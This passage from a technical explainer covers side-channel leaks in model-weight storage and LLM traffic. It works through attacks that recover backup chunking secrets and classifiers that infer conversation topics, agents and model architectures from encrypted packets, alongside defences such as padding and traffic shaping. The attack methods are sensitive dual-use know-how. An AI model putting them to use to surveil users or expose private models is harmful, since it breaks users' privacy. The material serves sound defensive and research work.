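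An agent that saves a compressed checkpoint after every step could be vulnerable too, because each checkpoint gives the attacker another measurement. But the rest of the transcript grows between checkpoints, which makes small differences in size harder to see. The owner can remove the risk by not compressing secrets together with text from outsiders.

Compression can leak information even if the attacker controls none of the text. *Chunking Attacks on File Backup Services using Content-Defined Chunking* (Alexeev, Percival and Zhang, 2025) gives the example of someone who copies their own genetic variants into a public reference genome. A piece of the file with one variant compressed to 7,050 bytes if the variant was C or G and to 7,051 if it was A or T, so its length revealed one of the two bits needed to identify the variant. In a piece with five variants, the 1,024 possible combinations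 produced nine different lengths, which revealed 2.6 of the 10 bits on average. One combination had a length of its own, so anyone who saw that length would know all five variants.

A fine-tuned model is likewise a public file with private changes, but it has billions of changes and only one total length. The length of a 62 GB file is a 36-bit number, so it can reveal at most 36 bits about the weights. Compression can also mislead an observer. It shrank Peng and colleagues' full checkpoint from about 61 to 44.5 GB, so someone who assumed two bytes per weight would conclude that the model had 22 billion weights instead of 30 billion.

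### How content-defined chunking works

Backup programs and model repositories often hold many versions of the same file. They save space by cutting each version into chunks and storing only the chunks they don't already have. Cutting files into chunks of a fixed size works badly if someone inserts data. Cut into chunks of five, the digits 3141592653 become 31415 and 92653. With a 7 inserted at the front, they become 73141, 59265 and 3, and no chunk is the same as before.

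Content-defined chunking chooses the places to cut from the data itself. Suppose the rule is to cut after any digit that, added to the digit before it, gives a multiple of 4. The original string becomes

31 | 415926 | 53

and the string with the extra 7 becomes

731 | 415926 | 53.

Only the first chunk is new.

The backup program Restic applies the same idea to bytes:

1. It calculates a hash of the last 64 bytes.
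2. It moves forward one byte and updates the hash by removing the oldest byte and adding the newest. This is called a rolling hash, and it is much faster than hashing all 64 bytes again.
3. It cuts wherever the last 21 bits of the hash are zero. This happens about once every 2²¹ bytes, or 2 MiB. The program also enforces a minimum and a maximum length.
4. It compresses and encrypts each chunk separately and uploads the ones that the server doesn't have.

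The server can't read the chunks, but it can measure their lengths. A network observer can often work out these lengths too, because the last packet of a chunk is usually shorter than the others.

### Chunk lengths as a fingerprint

The fragment lengths depend on the content, so their sequence (2, 6, 2 in the toy example) works as a fingerprint. Anyone who has the same file and knows the rule can cut their own copy and look for the same sequence on the server.

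Alexeev and colleagues estimate that each chunk length carries about 16 bits of information in Percival's backup service, Tarsnap, and 21 bits in the backup programs Restic and Borg. A sequence of chunk lengths carrying 128 bits is enough to identify almost any file. That takes eight chunks (about 0.5 MB of data) in Tarsnap and six or seven (about 13 MB) in Restic or Borg. They state that 1.6 MB is enough in general, but for Restic and Borg they appear to have confused bits with bytes.

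In a test on 10,000 songs from a known collection, the first two compressed chunk lengths were always enough to identify the album, and the first two or three were usually enough to identify the song. The exceptions were mostly songs whose files began with the same album cover.

Borg would split Llama 3.1 8B into around 7,700 chunks, so a server that knew the rule for cutting them could use their lengths to recognise an encrypted backup of the model with near certainty. If the owner had fine-tuned only some layers, the chunk lengths would still match in the others, which would reveal both the base model and the layers left unchanged.

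### Recovering a secret cut rule

Tarsnap, Borg and Restic try to prevent this by making part of the cut rule secret, so that different users' programs cut the same file in different places. Alexeev and colleagues worked out how a server could recover the secrets from where a program cuts files that the server knows.

Restic divides the window by a secret number (strictly a polynomial, but whole numbers work similarly). Suppose the secret is the two-digit prime 97, and the program cuts wherever the remainder is a multiple of 10. It cuts at a window with the value 1,000, because 1,000 = 10 × 97 + 30. An attacker who knows the 1,000 but not the secret subtracts each possible remainder from 1,000 and looks for a two-digit prime factor larger than that remainder. Only 990, which is divisible by 11, and 970, which is divisible by 97, have one. A second cut, at 1,174, rules out 11, because dividing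 by 11 would leave a remainder of 8, which is not a multiple of 10.

The real attack tries 2³² remainders and needs three cuts. The table lists the best attacks on each program.

| Program | What the attacker needs | Chunks | Computing steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restic | Files it knows | 3 | 2⁴⁴, several times more with compression |
| Borg, without compression | Files it knows | 391 | about 2³³ |
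| Borg, with compression | To get the user to back up prepared files | 512 | 2⁴² |
| Tarsnap | To get the user to back up prepared files | 510 | 2⁴² |

For Borg without compression, each cut gives 21 linear equations, so 391 cuts are enough to solve for all 8,192 secret bits. Solving the equations takes 2³³ steps by the formula Alexeev and colleagues give, although their table lists 2²¹. An ordinary computer can manage either. For Tarsnap, the prepared files contain only two byte values each, which lets the attacker find the secrets a few at a time. Alexeev and colleagues estimate that this attack takes a few hundred processor-hours, so a few hundred cores could finish it in under an hour.

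Alexeev and colleagues expect the attacks to work in practice once an attacker has handled special cases and the details of each program. They conclude that compression prevents attacks that rely only on known files, because the attacker can no longer be sure of a chunk's original length. This contradicts their table, which includes such an attack on Restic with compression.

Compression may also protect Borg less when the known file is a public model. BF16 weights hardly shrink under LZ4, Borg's default compression, so the server could closely estimate the original lengths from the compressed ones. An owner who backs up a private model next to its public base may therefore give the server the known file it needs.

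An attacker who knows the cut rule and can write text next to a secret can learn the secret. Suppose a file contains a yes-or-no answer followed by the attacker's text. The attacker calculates the rolling hash for both answers and chooses characters until only one answer would cause a cut. This takes about 8,192 bytes of text for Borg or Restic, and can take as few as 64 for Tarsnap. An agent's memory file could be vulnerable in the same way if it mixes private notes with text from web pages.

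### Choosing the cuts with AES

The *Chunkers* page in the documentation for BorgBackup's development version describes three new methods that use AES to choose the cuts. They follow a design that Truong, Merz and colleagues published in 2025. A rolling hash turns the last 64 bytes into a 64-bit number, AES encrypts this number under a second secret key, and the program cuts if the last bits of the result are zero. AES output looks random to anyone without the key, so the cut points no longer give the server equations to solve.

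Two different windows might still have the same hash, in which case the program treats them alike. The security proof therefore weakens as the program processes more data. With n positions and a probability ε that two given windows collide, the attacker's advantage is at most about

n² × ε.

The formula no longer guarantees anything at a value of 1. The program checks about one position per byte, so the last column of the table follows from the formula. BorgBackup measured the speeds on one core of an Apple M-series processor.

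| Method | Speed | ε | Data at which the formula reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| fastcdc, without AES | 1,261 MB/s | no proof | – |
| toeplitz-aes | 666 MB/s | 2⁻⁶⁴ | 4 GiB |
| rabin-aes | 661 MB/s | about 2⁻⁵⁵ | about 180 MiB |
| goldilocks-aes | 364 MB/s | about 2⁻⁵⁸ | 512 MiB |

According to the BorgBackup documentation, the proof stays meaningful up to "roughly tens of GiB" per key, and toeplitz-aes does best. The printed formula gives only 4 GiB for that method, and the page doesn't explain the difference. A 62 GB checkpoint is 14 times the lower limit and may exceed the higher one too. The documentation says that no attack on larger amounts of data is known, but the proof isn't meaningful beyond the limit. It suggests a longer hash, which would roughly double the computation for the rolling hash.

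At these speeds, finding the cuts in a 62 GB checkpoint takes 93 seconds with toeplitz-aes and 49 with fastcdc, a modest difference. Even with AES, a server that already knows how a user's program cuts a particular file can recognise that file, because the program must be able to recognise identical chunks to avoid storing them twice. Borg can also disguise the length of each chunk by padding it, which uses more storage.

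For checkpoints, an owner can avoid the problem by cutting the file into fixed-size chunks. Training changes the values of the weights but doesn't insert or remove any, so each weight stays in the same place from one version to the next. Fixed-size chunking therefore detects unchanged data about as well as content-defined chunking does. The chunk lengths reveal only the total size, but the server still sees which chunks are new.

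### Hugging Face's Xet

Hugging Face, which hosts a large share of the world's public models, stores them in a system called Xet that splits files into content-defined chunks of about 64 KB. A 62 GB checkpoint produces around 950,000 chunks. The rule for where to cut is public, so anyone with a copy of a file can calculate its chunk lengths.

The TLS connection ends at Hugging Face's service, so Hugging Face can read every chunk, even in a private repository, and learns nothing extra from the lengths. A network observer can't read the contents and doesn't normally see single chunks, because Xet packs many of them into larger blocks for transfer. The observer can see roughly how much data moves, and a small upload after a large one suggests that most of the new version was already in storage.

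If the owner encrypts the checkpoint before uploading it, Hugging Face can't read it, and Xet cuts the ciphertext at places unrelated to the weights, so the fragment lengths reveal only the total size. The owner loses the storage savings, because each version encrypted under a new key looks completely different. This hardly matters for checkpoints from reinforcement learning, because the scattered changes reach practically every 64 KB chunk anyway.

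### Limiting outbound traffic

Encryption doesn't hide the volume of a transfer, so a developer can hinder theft by limiting how fast data leaves the machines that hold its weights. Anthropic described this measure in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). At 1 megabit per second, a stolen 62 GB checkpoint would take almost six days to transfer, but a 108 MB patch would take only 14 minutes.

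## What timing and traffic patterns reveal

Someone who watches a connection sees the size of a file, when each packet passes, and in which direction. When a language model streams its reply, these patterns can reveal the topic of the conversation or which agent is running. In a bulk transfer of weights, the timing of individual packets reveals much less, but the schedule of transfers can still show when an owner trains and releases models.

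### What an observer records

Data crosses the Internet in packets, usually of at most 1,500 bytes. An observer can note the time t, the size s and the direction d of each one, so a trace of n packets is the list

(t₁, s₁, d₁), (t₂, s₂, d₂), …, (tₙ, sₙ, dₙ).

Observers can measure gaps (the time between two packets), bursts (unbroken runs of packets in one direction), and duration (the time from the first packet to the last). They normally also see the network address at each end, from which they can often identify whose service the user is contacting.

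Suppose a laptop sends 900 bytes to a language model. After 0.8 seconds it starts to receive packets of 120, 118 and 125 bytes, 0.03 seconds apart. The trace has an outgoing burst of 900 bytes and an incoming burst of 363 bytes.

Language models write one token at a time, and many services send each token, or a small group of them, as soon as it is ready. Encryption doesn't hide length, so packet sizes follow the lengths of the tokens. The gaps between packets follow the time the model needs to compute each token.

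### How an attacker trains a classifier

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to a trace. An attacker can build one without breaking any encryption:

1. The attacker chooses the labels, such as six kinds of task.
2. They send prompts of each kind to the service as an ordinary customer and record the traffic. They wrote the prompts, so they know the right label for every trace.
3. They reduce each trace to a list of numbers called features, such as the median gap and the largest burst.
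4. A learning program finds combinations of features that predict the label. A random forest, for example, builds many decision trees. Each tree asks a series of questions, such as whether the median gap exceeds 30 milliseconds, and the trees then vote.
5. The attacker tests the classifier on traces from new prompts.
6. They record a victim's traffic, compute the same features and let the classifier choose a label.

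The prompts in the fifth step have to be new, because otherwise the classifier could score well by recognising particular prompts, which would not help against a victim who writes their own.

### Detecting one sensitive topic

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether an observer could pick out conversations about the legality of money laundering. They sent 100 versions of a question on this topic to each of 28 language models, repeating each version 100 times. They also sent 11,716 unrelated Quora questions, once each. They then trained three kinds of classifier and tested them on 20 versions of the question not used in training.

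Recall is the share of target conversations that the classifier finds, and precision is the share of flagged conversations that are targets. A classifier that flags more conversations usually gains recall and loses precision. McDonald and Bar Or combined precision at all levels of recall into one score. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and random guessing scores about 50%.

The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. The paper's text puts these 17 above 98%, but its results table shows only 12 above 98%. The lowest score was 71%. The next table shows how one classifier, a neural network for sequences, performed on five of the models using only packet sizes, only timing, or both.

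| Model | Tokens per message | Size only | Timing only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 1.0 | 100.0% | 64.3% | 99.9% |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 1.0 | 98.3% | 75.4% | 98.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.0 | 80.1% | 80.0% | 91.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 55.3 | 78.3% | 81.6% | 82.4% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 2.2 | 70.5% | 67.7% | 71.2% |

For the first two models, adding timing to packet sizes did not improve the classifier. It helped a lot for Claude 3 Haiku, whose service put about six tokens in each message, which obscures the length of each token. Grouping tokens can't fully explain the differences in scores, because the classifier scored lowest on Nova Lite, which had only about two tokens per message.

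An attacker with more data might do better. McDonald and Bar Or collected 121,111 conversations with GPT-4o and found that scores kept rising with the amount of training data. These results describe services as they were in 2025, and OpenAI and Microsoft have since added random padding to their streamed replies.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *NETECHO* that they reconstructed, on average, about 70% of the information in medical and legal conversations.

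### When the target is rare

Almost half of the conversations that McDonald and Bar Or collected were about money laundering. On a real network the share would be tiny, and even a good classifier could then produce mostly false alarms. If π is the share of conversations that are targets, r is the recall and f is the share of other conversations that the classifier wrongly flags, then

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

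Suppose an Internet provider watches a million conversations, of which 100 are about money laundering. Its classifier finds half of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other conversations. It raises 50 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 5% of its alarms are correct. For half of them to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only one conversation in 20,000.

McDonald and Bar Or calculated precision for this same ratio of 10,000 unrelated conversations to each target. They project 100% precision for 17 models at 20% recall, and for eight models at 50% recall.

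These projections rest on very few errors. For four other models, precision at 50% recall is 10.5%, which is what a single false alarm among 2,343 unrelated questions would give. That number is a fifth of 11,716, so it is probably the size of the test set. A result of 100% would then mean that the classifier raised no false alarms in 2,343 tries. A classifier with a true false-alarm rate of 0.13% would still have about a 5% chance of raising none, and its precision in the example would be below 4%. McDonald and Bar Or advise reading these figures conservatively.

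The attack can be useful even with low precision. In the example, targets are almost 500 times as common among the flagged conversations as among all conversations. That would help an agency that can investigate a thousand people by other means. But a censor who automatically blocked every flagged user would block 20 other people for each target.

An observer can also wait for a second alarm from the same user. If the errors were independent, two conversations would both set off false alarms one time in a million. But they probably aren't, because a law student who often asks about fraud might set off the classifier repeatedly.

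### Recognising the kind of task

Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, measured how much timing and size each contribute. They wrote 60 prompts in six categories, including summarising, programming and mathematics, and sent each prompt 100 times to each of ten models. For each model, they trained a random forest on 48 prompts and tested it on the other 12.

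The requests gave away part of the answer. Their median sizes ranged from 78 to 1,388 bytes depending on the category, and the classifier reached 51.7% accuracy from the requests alone. Pouryousef and colleagues therefore also tested it on the replies alone. It chose the right category 67.4% of the time, compared with 16.7% for random guessing. (The paper's abstract gives 76.7%, which doesn't match its results.)

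| Features of the reply | Accuracy with these alone | Accuracy without these |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | 55.4% | 60.1% |
| Packet size | 49.1% | 59.0% |
| Rate | 42.2% | 67.4% |
| Total volume | 37.1% | 67.3% |
| Order | 36.6% | 65.6% |

Timing was the most informative group of measurements by itself. Removing packet size hurt the classifier's performance slightly more than removing timing did, so each contains information that the other lacks. The classifier did not need total volume, because the more detailed measurements already reflect it. It most often confused programming with mathematics, both of which tend to produce long answers in several steps.

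The researchers ran the models on their own server and recorded the traffic close to it, which favoured the attacker because the gaps contained little of the random delay that a long Internet route adds. Each test also had only 12 prompts for six categories, or about two per category, so a few unusual prompts could change the accuracy considerably.

From the same traffic, the classifier also identified which of the ten models had answered with 95.7% accuracy, or 94.2% using bursts alone. It easily distinguished two models built on the same base, Qwen3-14B, so it was recognising a particular model as its server delivered it, not just an architecture.

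### Recognising an agent

Agents leave more distinctive traces than plain conversations because they stop to use tools. A web search produces one burst of traffic when the results arrive and another when the agent summarises them. An image generator sends some text, pauses and then sends a large file.

In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) built a classifier, AgentPrint, to recognise 50 specialised agents. They divided each trace into short time slots and counted the packets and bytes in each. On F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, AgentPrint scored 0.866. When the test included agents from outside the 50, the median score stayed above 0.80.

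The researchers wrote prompts to trigger each agent's main function, but real users' prompts don't always do that. For example, someone who asks an email-writing agent a casual health question may get a plain text reply that looks like any other agent's.

Zhang and colleagues then tried to guess users' occupations from the agents they use. They divided occupations into 12 groups and had the program pick three for each user. The right group was among the three for 73.9% of simulated users in occupations where language models are especially useful, and 58.9% of simulated users across all occupations. For 49 real participants, the figure was 69.1%. If the groups were equally common, picking three at random would include the right one 25% of the time.

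Pouryousef and colleagues studied teams of two to five agents, all using the same model, that worked on ten kinds of task, such as fixing software and analysing contracts. A classifier identified the kind of task from the traffic between the agents and the model with about 86% accuracy. It still reached 54 to 59% without any information about sizes, compared with 10% for guessing. An observer who could see only one agent's traffic reached 66.5% or 78%, depending on how the team was organised.

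These results matter for stored agent state too. An agent that saves an encrypted checkpoint after every step produces a series of uploads, and the gaps between them show how long each step took. A storage provider might therefore recognise the task from the timing of the uploads, although none of these experiments tested that.

### Recognising a model during training

In federated learning, several devices train a shared model without pooling their data. A server sends them the current weights, each device trains on its own data and returns an update, and the server combines the updates into new weights. An observer sees a repeating cycle of download, quiet period and upload.

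Larger models produce larger transfers. The length of the quiet period depends on how much computation the model needs, which can differ even between models with the same number of weights.

In *FLARE*, Shuvo, Hossain and colleagues (2025) recorded encrypted Wi-Fi traffic from three devices training small models. Their classifier used this traffic to distinguish convolutional networks, common for images, from recurrent networks, common for sequences such as sensor readings. With recordings of about five minutes, it reached F1 scores of 0.98 to 0.99 on architectures in its training data. When they added architectures that were not in that data, the scores fell to between 0.88 and 0.91.

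Differences in the data or in model size, rather than architecture, could account for part of the classifier's result. The recurrent networks trained only on sequences, while the convolutional networks typically trained on images.

A mobile network is harder to observe because outsiders can't see separate packets. But a 5G base station broadcasts unencrypted scheduling messages that set when each device may send or receive and how much. *FLINT* (Shuvo, Ashik and Hossain, 2026) collected these messages with a radio receiver and used them to distinguish convolutional networks, recurrent networks and transformers (the type behind most language models), with an average F1 score of 0.930. A version that used simple statistics like FLARE's scored 0.834, so the rhythm of the training rounds added useful information.

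FLINT was supposed to reject traffic that belonged to none of the three architectures, but it rejected only 11.1% of such traffic and assigned the rest to one of the three. If one device in 100 were training a model and this rate applied to the other 99, FLINT would wrongly identify about 88 of them as training one.

Shuvo and colleagues also showed how an attacker could disrupt training by jamming one device's uploads. When the server had to wait for every device, jamming lengthened a round from the normal 44 seconds to an average of 243. The attacker needs to know when the device is about to upload, but the delay would occur whatever kind of model the device was training.

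### How far the results carry

Most of these classifiers choose from a fixed list. A request for a love poem doesn't fit any of the six categories that Pouryousef and colleagues used, but the classifier will assign one anyway. Their accuracy at identifying the model also fell as the list grew, from 98.5% with five candidates to 92.2% with 20, and an observer of real traffic may have to choose among far more.

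Changes to the software can make an old classifier unreliable. Adding instructions around each prompt reduced accuracy in identifying the model from 93.2% to 69.5%. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the output is, lowered accuracy to as little as 75%. The accuracy of a classifier trained on one way of organising a team of agents fell from 83% to 52% when Pouryousef and colleagues tested it on another. The attacker can collect new traces after each change, so an update mainly makes more work for the attacker. McDonald and Bar Or needed at most 21,716 queries per model, which many attackers could afford.

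It also matters whether an observer can separate one user's traffic from another's, which Pouryousef and colleagues assume is possible. Two people behind the same home router usually have separate connections to a service, which an observer can tell apart by their port numbers. A virtual private network (VPN) that carries many users through one encrypted tunnel hides the port numbers, so an observer of the tunnel has to work out which packets belong together.

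Changing a device's identifier may not prevent this. FLARE relied on fixed hardware addresses, but 5G devices receive new identifiers when they reconnect. In a ten-minute recording, FLINT's software correctly matched eight identifiers to three devices using the times when each was active. This was much easier with three devices than it would be in a busy mobile network.

### Why bulk transfers are different

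A checkpoint is complete before its transfer begins, so the sender transmits it as fast as the connection allows. A 62 GB checkpoint fills about 42 million packets, nearly all the same size, and the gaps between them depend mainly on the connection's speed and other traffic. Two checkpoints of the same size should therefore produce similar traces, even if one contains a chatbot and the other a protein model.

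The separation isn't perfect. A sender that compresses or encrypts data during the transfer may be slower than the network, and its pauses could then depend on its processor or the data. With sparse patches, the trainer may also start sending some parts before it finishes preparing others.

No published experiment appears to test what an observer can infer from the timing of encrypted transfers of large-model weights. FLARE and FLINT come closest, but they involve models small enough to train on a laptop, and much of their information comes from the computation between transfers. What follows is therefore an inference from how training systems work.

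### What the schedule of transfers can show

A relay's operator can follow a training run by counting updates. At one patch every six minutes, as in Miahi and Belilovsky's deployment, the relay would carry about 2,400 patches in ten days. If each patch covered one to eight training steps, that would be between 2,400 and 19,200 steps. If the patches stopped for three hours, the operator could infer that the trainer had crashed or paused. If they never resumed, the run had probably ended.

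In a run like INTELLECT-2, the gap between a worker's download of new weights and its first upload of answers is the longest it could have spent producing those answers. An observer could compare this gap across many workers to tell which had faster hardware, though a long gap might also mean that a worker had received a harder problem.

Transfers can also reveal an upcoming release, because a company has to copy a model's weights to the servers that will run it before launch. An operator of a content delivery network might see a new 62 GB file go to 12 regions on the same day and expect an announcement soon. But launches are rare, which causes the same problem as in Whisper Leak. If the company copies new weights every week but announces a model only once every 13 weeks, a single large transfer is weak evidence of a launch. A transfer to an unusually large number of regions would be stronger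 evidence.

The amount of traffic a relay sends out gives an estimate of the number of recipients. A relay that sends out 620 GB of a 62 GB checkpoint has delivered the equivalent of ten copies. These may have gone to ten workers, or to 20 that each fetched half the checkpoint elsewhere. The recipients' network addresses help distinguish these cases, but several workers in one data centre can share an address, and a worker that reconnects may get a new one. An observer on the trainer's connection would see only the copies sent to the relays and could not count the workers that download from them.

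## Padding and traffic shaping

An owner can hide the size of a transfer by padding it with bytes that carry no information, and can hide its timing by traffic shaping, which means changing when data is sent. Both use extra bandwidth or take extra time. In all the examples below, the owner's own systems log the true size, recipient and time of every real transfer before the software adds any padding. Outsiders learn less from the traffic, but the owner can still use the logs to tell dummy data from stolen data.

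### Padding the file or the connection

Padding works against different observers depending on where the sender adds it. If the sender pads the checkpoint before encrypting it, the padding becomes part of the ciphertext, and both a network observer and a storage relay see only the padded size. The sender encrypts the true length along with the checkpoint so that the recipient can remove the padding. Any compression has to happen before padding, because otherwise it would shrink the padding.

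The sender can instead pad the connection, for example by adding dummy bytes to the TLS traffic. The machine at the other end removes them. If that machine is a storage relay, it sees the true size of every object, just as it can read a message that only TLS protects.

Some relays only forward the packets of an encrypted tunnel between sender and recipient. They can't remove the padding, so they learn no more about sizes than an observer does. A storage relay has to keep each object until the recipient asks for it, so it also sees when somebody uploads, downloads or deletes an object, even if the object is padded.

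### Equal-sized fragments

The lowest-overhead defence is to split the encrypted file into equal segments and pad the last one. For the 62 GB checkpoint and 1 MiB segments, this adds about 200 KB. It hides the tensor sizes from the relay and the observer, but not the file's total size. The relay also sees which segments a recipient requests, so a recipient that fetches only one layer reveals roughly where that layer is in the file.

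Padding files to a multiple of a small block size does little to hide which file someone has. *Reducing Metadata Leakage from Encrypted Files and Communication with PURBs* (Nikitin, Barman and colleagues, 2018) reports that 83% of 56,517 Ubuntu software packages had a size no other package shared. Rounding every size up to a multiple of 512 bytes left most of them unique.

### Rounding the total size up

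Larger files need larger blocks. The simplest rule is to round up to the next power of two, which leaves only 37 possible sizes up to 68.7 GB, but can almost double a file. Nikitin and colleagues propose a cheaper rule called Padmé. For a file of L bytes, it works as follows:

1. Find E, the largest whole number for which 2ᴱ is no larger than L.
2. Find S, the number of binary digits needed to write E.
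3. Round L up to a multiple of 2ᴱ⁻ˢ.

A size of 62 GB lies between 2³⁵ and 2³⁶ bytes, so E is 35. In binary, 35 has six digits (100011), so S is 6. The sender therefore rounds up to a multiple of 2²⁹, or 536,870,912 bytes, which gives 116 blocks, or 62.277 GB. The extra 277 MB is 0.45% of the file and takes less than four seconds to send at INTELLECT-2's transfer rate.

Padmé allows 64 sizes between 2³⁵ and 2³⁶ bytes, and about 940 in total up to 2³⁶. It enlarges a file by at most 11%, when a 9-byte file grows to 10 bytes, and this maximum falls as files get larger. In tests by Nikitin and colleagues, Padmé reduced the share of Ubuntu packages with a unique size from 83% to 3%, and the share of YouTube videos from 87% to 3%. It added 2 to 4% to the data on average, while padding to the next power of two added 43 to 47%.

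Those collections contain many files of similar size, but there are few widely used base models. The table applies both rules to some sizes from earlier sections.

| File | True size | Padmé | Next power of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.06 GB | 16.11 GB | 17.18 GB |
| Qwen3 8B | 16.38 GB | 16.51 GB | 17.18 GB |
| 31-billion-weight checkpoint | 62 GB | 62.28 GB | 68.72 GB |
| Sparse patch | 140 MB | 142.6 MB | 268.4 MB |

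Rounding the file size up to a power of two hides whether a private model comes from Llama or Qwen, and in this case it adds only 5 to 7% to the size. Padmé doesn't hide this, because the padded sizes still differ. An owner should therefore list the models that an outsider might consider and pad to a size that several of them share.

### Random padding and repeated transfers

Adding a random amount of padding looks like a stronger defence, but Nikitin and colleagues point out that an adversary can usually cancel out the randomness over many observations. Suppose a sender adds between 0 and R bytes to a file of length L, with every amount equally likely. The average padded size is L + R/2. Someone who knows R and averages n transfers can estimate L with a typical error of

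R / √(12n).

If R is 1 GB, an observer who sees one transfer of the 62 GB checkpoint can estimate its size with an error of about 290 MB. Averaging a hundred transfers reduces the error to 29 MB. The smallest of the hundred is a better estimate still, since it is typically only about 10 MB larger than the true file. This random padding also adds 500 MB per transfer on average, more than Padmé does.

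A fixed rule such as Padmé always pads the same length to the same size, so a relay learns nothing more by seeing that length repeatedly. Random padding chosen once per file gives the same protection for repeat downloads of that file, but not across a training run's full checkpoints, which all have the same length. If the trainer draws new padding for each checkpoint, a relay that receives one every 14 minutes will have a hundred samples of the padded size within a day.

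### Padding sparse patches

Sparse patches are harder to disguise because their size varies with training. Padmé pads a 140 MB patch to a multiple of about 4 MB, an increment too small to hide the larger changes in size. In the live run described earlier, the drop in patch size after the learning rate changed would still be obvious.

Padding each patch to the size of a full checkpoint would hide those changes, but it would eliminate the bandwidth savings that patches are meant to provide. Each 140 MB patch would become 14 GB, 100 times as large. At one update every six minutes, a worker would download 3.4 TB a day instead of 34 GB, and each download would take 280 seconds at 400 megabits per second.

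A better compromise is to pad every patch to the same moderate size. If the share of changed weights peaks at 2%, the largest patches would be about 280 MB, so 300 MB would be enough. This roughly doubles the traffic, to 72 GB a day, but sending full checkpoints would take 47 times as much. The relay and any observer would still know that the transfers were patches, but they couldn't track the learning rate from patch sizes. The sender would have to split any patch over 300 MB in two, which would reveal that it was unusually large.

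### Size obfuscation in Borg

Borg's "obfuscate" option pads chunks, which hides their true sizes from the storage server because the server stores the padding too. BorgBackup describes the option as complementary to choosing chunk boundaries with AES, and a calculation shows why an owner may need both.

If Borg rounded each chunk's size by Padmé's rule, only 32 sizes would be permitted between 2 and 4 MiB. A typical chunk's size would still reveal about 5 bits, compared with 21 without padding. A server operator who knew where Borg cuts a file would then need about 26 chunks to recognise it, instead of six or seven. A backup of Llama 3.1 8B has around 7,700 chunks. Padding would therefore protect a short document much better than a model, for which the AES-based cuts matter more.

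### Batches and fixed schedules

Batching hides the size and timing of individual updates. A trainer could publish one patch for every ten training steps, so outsiders would see only the combined size. The workers would use older weights between patches, which limits how many steps the trainer can combine.

A fixed schedule also makes upload times independent of the trainer's work. The trainer uploads a 300 MB patch every six minutes, and if it has no new weights, it uploads an encrypted empty patch padded to the same size. The workers have to download the empty patches too, or the relay could identify the real ones. If the trainer crashes, another machine has to continue the uploads. With this schedule, the relay and the observer can't detect pauses in training, but they still see the network addresses, the interval and the approximate number of workers. The owner's log records which patches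 were empty.

Fixed schedules suit agents less well. An agent that uploads its state every five minutes, padded to a constant size, hides how long each step took but may lose up to five minutes of work in a crash. It also has to save its state before an action such as a payment. An extra upload would reveal that something important was about to happen, so the agent would have to wait for the next scheduled upload.

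### Sending at a constant rate

A constant-rate sender transmits equal-sized encrypted packets at equal intervals all day, using dummy packets when it has no real data to send. An observer can't tell when a real transfer begins or ends, or how large it is, but can still see the connection, its two addresses and its rate. A storage relay at the end of the connection can separate the real data from the dummy packets, unless the dummy packets are part of padded files that it also has to store.

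*NetShaper* (Sabzi, Vora and colleagues, 2023) tested this defence on 40 videos. The better classifier recognised more than 99% of the unprotected videos. With constant-rate sending, its accuracy fell to 2.5%, the same as random guessing.

The overhead of padding and traffic shaping depends on how quickly the data has to arrive. The table shows the options for a worker that needs one 140 MB patch every six minutes.

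| Constant rate | Time to deliver the patch | Data sent in six minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 Mbit/s | 350 s | 144 MB |
| 40 Mbit/s | 28 s | 1.8 GB |
| 400 Mbit/s | 2.8 s | 18 GB |

The lowest rate requires almost no dummy data, but each patch finishes arriving just as the next one is ready. At the highest rate, the connection carries about 130 times as much data as the worker needs. Constant-rate sending adds proportionally less traffic on connections that are already busy. If a trainer sends a full checkpoint every 20 minutes and each takes 14 minutes to send, filling the remaining six minutes with dummy data adds 43% to the traffic.

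### Shaping with a differential privacy guarantee

Sabzi and colleagues designed NetShaper to waste less when traffic varies. It runs a tunnel between two trusted networks, and each end does the following:

1. It puts outgoing data in a queue.
2. At fixed intervals, it measures the length of the queue and adds a random number, which may be negative.
3. It sends that many bytes. If the queue holds too little data, dummy bytes make up the difference, and if it holds too much, the rest waits.

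The random number provides differential privacy, a guarantee first developed for databases. Take two streams of traffic, d and d′, that differ by at most Δ bytes in any time window of a set length. Let M(d) be the traffic an observer sees when the application sends d. For any set of possible observations O,

P[M(d) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · P[M(d′) ∈ O] + δ.

If ε is 0.1, no observation is more than about 11% likelier with one stream than with the other, apart from a small allowance δ. If ε is 1, it can be 2.7 times as likely. For a single measurement, the random number comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation

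σ = (Δ / ε) · √(2 ln(1.25 / δ)).

A smaller ε requires more noise. For five-second windows of video, Sabzi and colleagues set Δ to 2.5 MB and δ to one in a million. With these settings, keeping the total ε at 1 over four measurements requires noise with a standard deviation of 18 MB, although the largest video segment is about 1.7 MB. An ε of 200 requires a standard deviation of less than 0.3 MB.

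The low-overhead setting defeated both classifiers that Sabzi and colleagues trained on shaped traffic from a simulator. Even the better one failed for values of ε up to about 1,000. But at an ε of 200, the formula allows one stream to make an observation e²⁰⁰ times as likely as the other, so it guarantees practically nothing, as they acknowledge. The evidence covers only these two classifiers, and a better one might succeed.

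The guarantee also weakens over time because each measurement reveals a little more. With an ε of 1 for each five-second window, the total ε reaches 8.9 for a five-minute video, which allows a ratio of about 7,500. For an hour, the total is 38.8.

The protection also assumes that the observer has no access to either end of the tunnel, which excludes a storage relay. The software must discard data that has waited longer than the window and prepare each batch within a fixed time, whatever the data contains. Sabzi and colleagues say they could not be certain of the longest preparation time on ordinary desktop computers.

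The delay depends mainly on the interval between measurements. With 128 clients requesting 1.4 MB files, the average response took 41 milliseconds at 10-millisecond intervals and 127 milliseconds at 100-millisecond intervals. The server's peak throughput fell from 800 to 700 requests per second. The extra bandwidth per user shrinks as more users share a tunnel, because the same noise protects all of them.

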